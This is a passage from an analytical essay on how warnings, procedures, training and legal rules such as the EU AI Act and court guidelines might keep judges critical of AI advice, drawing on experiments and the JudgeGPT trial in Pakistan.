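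Counting correct predictions is therefore a poor way to detect influence or a warning's effect on it. The researchers interpret the two-point gap as anchoring, but participants believed the COMPAS scores were genuine, so they may instead have treated them as evidence. Either way, an error in the score carried over into participants' own assessments.

The researchers did not add the caution to the altered scores. Doing so would have tested the Wisconsin approach more directly, because every participant would have received a score that was wrong by a known amount. Even then, participants might have struggled to spot the errors. A short profile contains little information that COMPAS does not already use, so a warned reader has little to check the score against.

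### More checking without better choices

A fairer test of a warning uses errors that a careful reader can find. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, set up such a test for hiring decisions. Their 93 participants, mostly psychology students in Austria, chose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs, using a dashboard that rated each applicant's suitability. The researchers planted three errors in each set of ratings: the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one because it failed to recognise an academic title. Participants could find these errors by opening the pages on the applicants' backgrounds.

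All participants read a basic description of the dashboard. One group was also told how the AI produced its ratings, that similar systems had made errors, and that it was essential to check all relevant information. Another group was told that European data protection law made them responsible for the decision and required them to verify the ratings, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

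| Average per participant | Basic description | Error warning | Responsibility notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Detail pages opened, second job | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Suitable applicants chosen, first job (out of 5) | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Suitable applicants chosen, second job (out of 5) | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Own rating of decision quality (out of 5) | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

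The error warning made people check more. For the first job, participants who read it opened nearly twice as many detail pages as those with only the basic description. For the second job, the difference in detail pages could have been due to chance, but warned participants spent about twice as long reading transcripts of a chatbot's conversations with applicants about their personalities, which did not contain the planted errors. A judge warned that AI summaries are unreliable could make a similar mistake by carefully checking every quotation in the summary of the eviction case but never looking for the tenant's missing emails.

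Warned participants did not choose significantly more suitable applicants. The groups were small, and unwarned participants already chose more than four out of five, which left little room for improvement. For the first job, the data are compatible with anything from a slight loss to a gain of about 0.7 applicants, which would be most of the possible improvement. For the second, the plausible range runs from a loss of about 0.45 to a gain of about 0.3.

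The warned group also rated their own decisions more highly. Two of the four questions behind that self-rating asked whether they had considered all the information and whether they had accepted the dashboard's ratings without checking them, so the higher self-rating may partly be an accurate report of extra effort. Self-ratings would still mislead a court that measured a warning's success by asking judges how well they had decided.

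Kupfer and colleagues assigned the warning at random, and its effect on participants' choices was too small to detect. They still conclude that organisations should tell people about possible errors to reduce automation bias and improve decisions. In support of this, participants who opened more detail pages tended to choose better applicants, with correlations of 0.49 for the first job and 0.34 for the second. But participants decided how much to check, so the correlations may arise because conscientious people both check more and choose better.

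Because everyone had to choose exactly five applicants, the score doesn't distinguish mistakes caused by trusting an inflated rating from those caused by doubting a correct one. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a warning can increase checking, but it provides little evidence about whether a warning helps people tell right advice from wrong.

The responsibility notice also told participants to verify the ratings, but it had no clear effect on their checking or their choices. One possible explanation is that learning that the system makes errors gave people a reason to check, and a legal duty did not. Kupfer and colleagues offer another, citing earlier research in which people performed better when they were responsible for how they reached a decision, but not when they were responsible for its outcome.

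### Seeing the system fail

Seeing a system make an error differs from reading that it makes errors. Kupfer and colleagues describe process-control studies by Manzey and colleagues and by Bahner and colleagues, in which people were trained on a support system that made mistakes. They later relied on the system less and checked its output more than people without that experience.

More checking is a better sign than less reliance, because people who check can still accept advice that turns out to be right. The people who turned against an algorithm in Dietvorst and colleagues' forecasting experiments could not look up the answer, so experience of failures may help most when users can verify the advice. A judge caught out by a case that an AI tool invented will probably look up the next case it cites. If a defendant rated low-risk commits a crime, the judge has also seen the tool fail, but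 has not learned how to recognise the next wrong score.

The most encouraging result for awareness comes from a 2000 flight-simulator study by Skitka and colleagues, which Kupfer and colleagues also describe. The researchers taught some participants about automation bias and encouraged them to verify the system's output. These participants performed better than those who received no such instruction and those who were only prompted to verify, which suggests that the explanation added something to the reminder. The training also differed from the Wisconsin cautions because it taught participants about a human weakness, not only about a fallible machine.

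In the same study, crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. This is a reason for caution about Agudo and colleagues' suggestion that a second person review the advice, at least if both people see the same output. Unlike pilots, who can check an automated warning against their instruments, bail judges have no such way to check a prediction.

### Telling readers that a machine wrote the text

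A label that identifies text as AI-written is the simplest kind of warning. It gives no reason to doubt the text, so readers have to think of their own. In the experiments by Aydin and Malle and by Gaube and colleagues, described earlier, such labels lowered some people's opinion of the advice or the adviser, but the advice still influenced them.

Neither study shows that a label helps people reject wrong advice. Aydin and Malle's cases were finely balanced, so neither side's argument was wrong.

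A label could still be useful when a judge would not otherwise know that AI was involved. Judge Neals, for example, had no reason to suspect that an intern's research came from ChatGPT. A label might have prompted someone to look up the cases, even if it did not make the text less persuasive.

### From lay people to judges

None of these experiments tested warnings on sitting judges. The participants were people with jury experience, online workers, students, doctors, and people operating simulated aircraft or industrial processes. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi identify a gap in the research on how judges respond to AI advice and how their responses vary with individual characteristics. That gap includes how judges respond to warnings.

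Judges might respond better to warnings than the participants did, because they have experience weighing unreliable evidence and usually have information about the defendant that the tool lacks. None of these experiments included arguments from lawyers, who can also bring a written warning to a judge's attention. In Wisconsin, for example, a defence lawyer can point to the caution about minority offenders and argue that a Black client's score deserves less weight. The judge would then have to consider the caution even after skimming past it in the report.

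On the other hand, participants saw the warning in a single session, while Wisconsin judges see the same text in every report with a COMPAS score and may eventually stop reading it.

A court could test whether a warning makes judges more critical by attaching it to a random half of its reports, though Wisconsin's courts can't do this with the Loomis cautions because they are compulsory. Suppose 35% of the advice is wrong and judges follow about 60% of all advice. Researchers would need roughly 3,300 cases for an 80% chance of detecting that a warning reduced how often judges follow wrong advice by 10 percentage points more than how often they follow right advice. They would also have to know whether the advice was right in each case, which rules out most defendants whom the judge detained.

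## Procedures, training and legal duties meant to keep judges critical

Warning judges about the software's influence leaves them to resist it by themselves. Courts can also change when a judge sees the advice, what the judge must write down, what the software shows and how judges learn to use it. Some of these measures aim to make judges more critical, while others reduce the harm from bad advice even if judges trust it as much as before.

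### Deciding before seeing the advice

The hardest step in undoing an influence is working out what the decision would have been without it. A judge who writes down a sentence of 24 months before opening the software's recommendation of 36 already has a record of that decision. Recording a sentence first also keeps the software out of the judge's first reading of the case. Dame Victoria Sharp, a senior English judge, has warned of "hidden dependencies that shape the answer" before the judge has finished reasoning, according to The Justice Gap's *Senior judge warns of dangers of ‘gradual drift’ towards AI justice*.

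The evidence on judging before seeing advice comes from lay people and is mixed. In the simulated criminal cases described earlier, people who judged first made better initial judgements, but wrong advice then made their final judgements worse. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) reanalysed Green and Chen's data from people who predicted a defendant's risk, saw the tool's estimate and predicted again. The first prediction was closer to the truth than the tool's in 36% of cases. In 32% of those, or about 12% of all predictions (0.36 × 0.32), seeing the tool's estimate made the person's prediction worse. Recording both decisions would let a court identify some of these cases later but would not prevent the damage.

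A provisional decision may also stop being independent of the software. In Noti and Chen's experiment, 1,096 online workers each assessed 50 defendants. Workers who never saw the tool's estimates put the risk at zero in 10.5% of their predictions, and these were more accurate than their predictions in general. The tool never estimated zero risk. Workers who saw its estimate for each defendant only after making their own prediction almost stopped predicting zero. A bail judge who has read thousands of scores might learn to imitate them in the same way. Comparing that judge's provisional and final decisions would then understate the software's influence.

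The main drawback of these measures is the time they take. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) report in *Courts of Tomorrow* that the trial judges they studied in Pakistan decide an average of 115 cases a month. Ten extra minutes per case would take about 19 hours a month, more than a quarter of the time these judges spend on legal research and writing judgments.

Forming a view first takes more work with a generative assistant, because the judge in the eviction case would have to read much of the file that the summary was supposed to replace. The judge could instead read only the two parties' statements and list the facts to check in the file, such as whether the landlord knew about the boiler. If the summary then mentioned no complaints, the judge would have a reason to search for them. None of these experiments tested this suggestion.

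### Reasons for following advice as well as overriding it

Kentucky's judges had to give a reason only when they overrode the recommendation. McLaughlin and Spiess's model can show how a rule like that shifts decisions. Suppose the system recommends detention, and let r be the effort of writing reasons, measured on the same scale as the costs of the two errors. If only an override requires reasons, release costs the judge an extra r however the defendant behaves, so the judge detains when

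p > (c_FP − r) / (c_FP + c_FN)

If both errors have a weight of 1 and the burden of writing reasons, r, is 0.2, requiring reasons only for release lowers the threshold for detention from a risk of 50% to 40%. If the judge has to write reasons either way, r adds the same amount to both options and the threshold returns to 50%. An equal duty therefore removes a pressure that the court itself created, but not the fear of blame.

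Jovchevski and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without the mathematics. When people must give lengthy reasons for departing from a system's recommendation, that recommendation becomes the standard they have to defend their own view against, and over time they become less willing to challenge it.

A duty to give reasons could also make judges check the advice before accepting it, but that depends on what counts as a reason. If "the system is usually right" counts, a judge could use it to justify following every recommendation, including the wrong ones. Jovchevski and colleagues consider that reason insufficient when there is evidence against the output and the stakes are high. A stricter rule would require the judge to name the facts that support the recommendation and the strongest fact against it.

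The evidence that having to give reasons keeps judges critical is indirect. Jovchevski and colleagues describe research by Skitka and colleagues in which people made fewer errors of omission and commission when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Accountability for a separate tracking task did not reduce these errors. Having to give reasons resembles accountability for accuracy only if someone, such as an appeal court, reads the reasons and compares them with the case file.

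Generative assistants further weaken the duty to give reasons. A judge who has accepted a recommendation can ask the assistant to write a paragraph defending it, and that paragraph will satisfy the duty even if the judge never looked at the evidence. Even sincere reasons don't prove that the judge reached the decision independently, because the recommendation can act as an anchor and bring to mind real, relevant facts that support it.

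### Software that questions the judge

Jovchevski and colleagues discuss two designs that make it harder to accept an output without thinking. Haselager and colleagues developed the first, the Reflection Machine, for medical decisions. It shows the user questions, such as why the system might have reached its result and which facts it might have missed. Veluwenkamp and Buijsman propose the second, "defeaters", which are messages that give a specific reason to doubt an output. The reason might be that the criminal record behind a score could belong to another man with the same name, or it might be evidence for the opposite result, such as the tenant's two emails.

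Both designs affect the checking stage, before the judge has settled on an answer. Evidence for the opposite result may also weaken the effect of an anchor.

Software could go further and write the best argument for each party. In Aydin and Malle's first experiment, people moved towards whichever argument they read, so showing a judge both arguments should remove much of the effect. But this works only if the two arguments are about equally good. If one party filed far more than the other, the judge might mistake an uneven pair of arguments for a balanced account.

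Jovchevski and colleagues expect questions to carry less risk of automation bias than answers, because a question doesn't assert a fact that might be false. But a question can still steer a judge. For example, "Did the tenant prove that she reported the fault?" favours the landlord without asserting anything. Defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a conclusion, do assert facts. If the same model writes the summary and searches it for gaps, it may miss the emails both times.

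Jovchevski and colleagues acknowledge that too many objections can also overload users or become a formality that they click through. They think unpredictable follow-up questions could prevent this. Their paper is philosophical and does not test either design. It cites a 2023 study by Vered and colleagues on a related idea, having the system explain its output. Explanations did not reliably stop people from accepting wrong suggestions and sometimes made them accept more.

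Judges can already use an ordinary AI assistant as a critic. Sarah Smith, a judge in Illinois, uses one partly to find weaknesses in holdings by testing them against case law, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Judge's Standing Order on AI Use Marks a Shift*. Perhaps few judges do this unprompted. In Pakistan, asking for a critique of their own reasoning was among judges' least common uses of the court's assistant.

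### Advice only when it is likely to help

Noti and Chen instead tested software that decides whether the user needs advice. Each worker first predicted a defendant's risk. A second program, trained on 6,250 predictions from an earlier experiment, then estimated whether the tool's figure was more accurate than the worker's. If so, the worker saw the figure and could revise the prediction. Other groups always saw the advice, never saw it, or saw it at random. For one last group, the researchers used the known outcomes to show the advice exactly when it was more accurate than the worker's prediction. The scores use the same formula as Green and Chen's.

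| When workers saw the advice | Average score | Weight given to the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | not applicable |
| After every prediction | 0.770 | 0.32 |
| At random, in about a third of cases | 0.755 | 0.77 |
| When the program expected it to help | 0.781 | 0.81 |
| Exactly when it was more accurate | 0.825 | 0.79 |

The tool's own estimates scored about 0.80. Workers who saw advice selectively therefore achieved about three quarters of the improvement they would have got by copying the tool, compared with about 60% for those who always saw it. Showing advice less often was not enough by itself, since workers who saw it at random did worse than those who always saw it.

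Selective advice also changed which mistakes people made. Noti and Chen counted any prediction above 30% as "high risk". Workers with selective advice wrongly rated 22.9% of the defendants who kept to the terms of their release as high risk, compared with 38.0% for workers who always had advice. But workers with selective advice also wrongly rated 51.4% of the defendants who broke the terms as low risk, compared with 41.8% for those who always had advice. About a third of defendants broke the terms, so selective advice led to roughly 32 errors per 100 defendants instead of 39. In a bail court, that would mean fewer unnecessary detentions but more failed releases, which the public sees and blames on the judge.

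None of this made people more critical. They gave advice far more weight when it was rare, and even among workers who received it at random, those who saw it less often followed it more closely. Noti and Chen suggest that people value scarce advice more and get used to constant advice. The program decided for them when to trust the tool, and it was right 74% of the time. When it was wrong, it could show misleading advice to people who were unusually ready to accept it. A judge might also take the absence of advice as approval and stop checking, which would be an error of omission.

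To build such a program, a court would need records of what its judges predicted before seeing any advice and of how the defendants then behaved. The program could learn nothing about people whom judges detained, because no one can observe how they would have behaved if released (the selective labels problem). Every defendant in Noti and Chen's data had been released.

### The JudgeGPT trial

Training is meant to teach judges how to protect themselves from AI's influence. In the largest test of such training, Mehmood and colleagues randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges from 118 district courts to three groups. They worked with the judiciary to build JudgeGPT, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. It searches about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes for passages relevant to the judge's question, adds the ten best matches to the prompt, and cites them in footnotes that the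 judge can open.

| Group | Judges | Extra logins per judge | Extra prompts per judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeGPT and training in its use | 1,197 | 56 | 212 |
| JudgeGPT and a general technology course | 180 | 10 | 25 |
| General technology course only | 182 | comparison group | comparison group |

The targeted training consisted of six 90-minute evening lectures over three weeks, plus assignments and a final project. Judges practised research, summarising and drafting with JudgeGPT. They also saw examples of helpful and misleading answers, and learned to check its output against the sources. The general course covered legal research tools, machine learning and the biases of AI, but not how to use JudgeGPT. All three groups therefore learned something about AI's weaknesses, so the trial had no comparison group without that knowledge.

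Mehmood and colleagues report that the targeted training increased AI use fourfold, though the increase ranges from about threefold to more than eightfold depending on the measure. Some of the increase presumably came from the targeted course's assignments, which required AI. But the gap in use between the two groups with access kept widening for 40 weeks, long after the course ended.

Training also changed how judges used JudgeGPT. Trained judges used it more for improving text and summarising, and less for open legal questions not tied to a particular statute or precedent, than did judges who had access and the general course. The lecturers had warned that such questions are especially likely to produce invented answers. A judge can easily check whether the software has improved a paragraph they wrote, but summaries are harder to check because they may leave things out.

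Nearly 60% of prompts asked for information about law or procedure. In about another fifth, the judge had apparently already reached a conclusion and wanted help with the text. But roughly one in five asked JudgeGPT to assess the right decision, produce reasoning or write an order with little input from the judge. This is hard to reconcile with Mehmood and colleagues' conclusion that judges did not treat JudgeGPT as an autonomous decision maker. Targeted training seems to have encouraged judges to reach their own conclusion first. But if a fifth of prompts in both groups delegated substantive work, that would be about 42 such prompts per judge with targeted training and 5 per judge with only the general course. Training could therefore make each use safer while also giving the software many more chances to influence decisions.

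A district where about 20% of judges had received early access and training also resolved an estimated 1,848 more cases a year (6.3%) than one where none had. The appeal rate did not rise, and may have fallen slightly. Mehmood and colleagues take this as a sign that the courts worked faster without losing quality.

Appeal rates are a weak test of whether judges caught the software's mistakes. Appeals take years in Pakistan, so the researchers couldn't yet see how many rulings higher courts reversed. They also had figures only for whole districts, so a 10% rise in appeals against the trained 20% of judges would have raised the district's rate by only about 2%. A well-written ruling may also persuade the losing party not to appeal, even if it is wrong.

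Mehmood and colleagues also had a GPT model compare rulings each judge wrote before and after the trial. The model rated the later ruling higher in about 59% of comparisons for trained judges with access and 42% for judges without access. Two Pakistani lawyers agreed with the model's ratings about as often as they agreed with each other, which is some evidence that the ratings reflect real quality. But the ratings were based on the clarity, presentation of facts and reasoning of the finished text, and a ruling that omits the tenant's emails can score well on all of these.

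The main results and the trial's registered outcomes include no measure of how often judges accepted wrong output. The registered outcomes are participation, use of the tool, features of the judgments, opinions about AI and expected productivity. The trial can therefore show that training changed how much judges used the assistant and for what, but not whether it made them better at rejecting its mistakes. The number of mistakes that get past a judge depends on three things:

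accepted errors = outputs × share that are wrong × share of wrong outputs accepted

Suppose a judge with only the general course receives 25 outputs, 10% of them wrong, and accepts half of the wrong ones, or 1.25 errors on average. Suppose a trained judge receives 212 outputs but chooses safer tasks, so only 4% are wrong, and checks more carefully, accepting 30% of the wrong ones, or about 2.5 errors. The trained judge is more critical but still accepts twice as many errors in total, though far fewer per output. The trial measured the number of outputs well, gives a rough idea of how the share of wrong outputs may have changed, and provides no figure for how many of the wrong outputs judges accepted.

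The study's results don't support the warning in an appendix that access without targeted training may reduce the quality of judgments. In the main analysis, the estimate for that group was slightly positive and very uncertain. The participants had volunteered, and the best could win a trip to a symposium in Zurich, so ordinary judges sent on a compulsory course might respond less to training.

Other training plans have less evidence to support them. A 2026 proposal for training judges in Uzbekistan describes a model but does not test it. Law360's *NY State Courts Release AI Rules For Judges, Staff* reports that New York's courts already require initial and continuing AI training for all judges. Such a rule ensures that judges hear about the risks, and the Pakistani trial suggests that they may also start using AI more.

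### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14(4)(b) of the EU's AI Act requires the supplier of a high-risk system to provide it in a way that enables the people overseeing it to remain aware of automation bias, the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. This duty falls on the supplier, so a judge who follows wrong advice without thinking does not break Article 14. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system, such as a court, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

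The Act deals with two of the three kinds of awareness distinguished earlier. Article 14(4)(a) covers knowledge of the system's limits, and (b) covers the general tendency to over-rely on it. Neither requires the system to help judges notice that their own view has shifted in a particular case. A record of the provisional decision would do that, but the Act doesn't require one.

A supplier might try to comply with Article 14(1) of the EU AI Act by printing a caution like the one in the Loomis case, which had no detectable effect on lay people's bail decisions. That may not be enough, because the article requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. A regulator could argue that a caution known to leave decisions unchanged does not make oversight effective. The supplier could reply that no experiment has tested such cautions on judges.

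These duties apply only to high-risk systems. In the justice system, these include software intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts of a case. An assistant that analyses the eviction file and drafts the order would normally qualify, but software for purely administrative work, such as removing names from published judgments, would not.

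Article 6(3) exempts a system on the high-risk list from the duties if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence the outcome of decisions. One ground is that the system only performs a preparatory task. The supplier of a summarising tool might well rely on this ground, yet a summary can reverse a judge's view of the facts without recommending anything. The supplier also makes this assessment itself, before the product goes on sale, when there may be no decisions from which to measure the product's influence. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, so software that scores a defendant's risk should stay in the high-risk category if the Act's list covers its use.

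The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to listed uses, such as those in courts.

### Rules that courts set for themselves

Judicial guidance usually addresses the judge more directly. *Navigating AI in the Judiciary* (2025), a set of American guidelines, comes close to requiring only that users be aware of the AI's influence. It tells them to "exercise vigilance" so that they do not become anchored to the AI's response, and it treats anchoring as another name for automation bias. The two call for different precautions. A judge can guard against automation bias by checking the output, but a judge who has confirmed every statement in a memo can still be anchored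 by the punishment it proposes.

England and Wales put more weight on verification. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), published on 9 October, guides senior judges and officials on adopting AI. It complements the same body's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), which sets out the main risks for individual judges and suggests ways to reduce them. Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026) reports that, under the new statement, the responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work and remains fully accountable. A central steering group oversees new tools and pilots.

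How much protection this gives depends on whether the judge can check the output. Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, used ChatGPT to write part of a judgment in 2023. He said he already knew the answer and could tell whether the response was acceptable. Most judges who ask an assistant to search 300 pages don't yet know what is there, so even if they check everything it finds, they can't tell whether it missed something.

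Sundaresh Menon, Singapore's chief justice, would restrict AI according to the kind of work it does. In a speech on the same day as the English statement, he argued that the case for AI is strongest when it acquires information, weaker when it analyses material or proposes outcomes, and weakest when it formulates a judge's reasons (Supreme Court of Singapore's *Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon Highlights the Importance of Human Judgment* (2026)). This ranking addresses the risk that software will take over judging, but it addresses the risk of omission less well, because a system can lose the emails while acquiring information. Menon also warned that a tool's design, the workflow around it or a user's habits can make a sound use unsafe.

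Quebec's courts forbid judges to use generative AI for legal reasoning, assessing evidence or deciding outcomes, according to Global News' *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning*. Judges may use it to revise or translate text they have already written, which keeps it away from most of the decision. They may also use it to locate information within specified sources. The guidelines forbid any use that has the "effect or purpose" of determining the legal outcome. Judges know why they run a search, but it is much harder for them to know its effect on their decision because people often miss this kind of influence. A judge could therefore break the rule in good faith without ever realizing it.

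The Gujarat High Court's policy goes further and bars AI from any part of judicial reasoning, including sorting evidence, and from writing judgments, even if a judge reviews them afterwards, according to Business Standard's *Gujarat HC bars use of AI for decision-making, drafting of judgment*. A ban like this is meant to stop the influence before it begins, so it does not rely on judges recognising that influence in themselves. But judges also lose any good advice the software would have given. The ban also has to be enforced, and Judge Neals's chambers in New Jersey failed to do so when an intern used ChatGPT against the rules.

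Judge Smith in Illinois published an order explaining how she uses AI, and she says it never makes her decisions. Lawyers who know that a judge relies on AI summaries can draw attention to the most important documents, but they can't correct a summary they haven't seen.

### Whether anyone can check that a judge stayed critical

Compliance with a duty to remain aware is hard to verify, because awareness is a state of mind and people are bad at identifying what has influenced them. For example, nobody could test the Loomis trial judge's claim that the score had not changed the sentence.

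Courts can easily verify that a supplier displayed a warning or that a judge attended a course. In the Pakistani trial, more than 95% of the judges submitted at least one assignment. Such records show that an institution provided the warning or training, but not that any judge rejected a wrong answer.

Records of behaviour are more informative. Software like JudgeGPT, which links its statements to sources, could log whether a judge opened the cited cases before signing a ruling. A court could require this and check it afterwards. But a judge can open a source without reading it, and in the study by Kupfer and colleagues, participants who had been warned opened more pages but didn't choose significantly better applicants. The log also can't show whether a judge looked for documents the software never mentioned.

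The most direct check would be to test judges on practice files in which some of the software's output is wrong. Some would have to be correct, because otherwise a judge who rejected everything would get full marks. The test would harm no defendants, and researchers could compare trained judges with untrained ones. If each judge in the two JudgeGPT groups with access had received one planted error, and about half had accepted it, the trial would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 11 percentage points in acceptance between the groups. Several errors per judge would have made the test more sensitive. Judges who know they are being tested may be unusually careful, so their results would probably overstate how well they check the software in their ordinary work.

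Any of these records could also be used to pressure judges. Mehmood and colleagues list punitive monitoring among the foreseeable misuses of performance data like theirs. If a court administration could see how often each judge departed from the software's advice, it could put pressure on those who did so most, which would give judges a new reason to follow the advice. Publishing results only for groups of judges would reduce that danger and still show whether the training worked.
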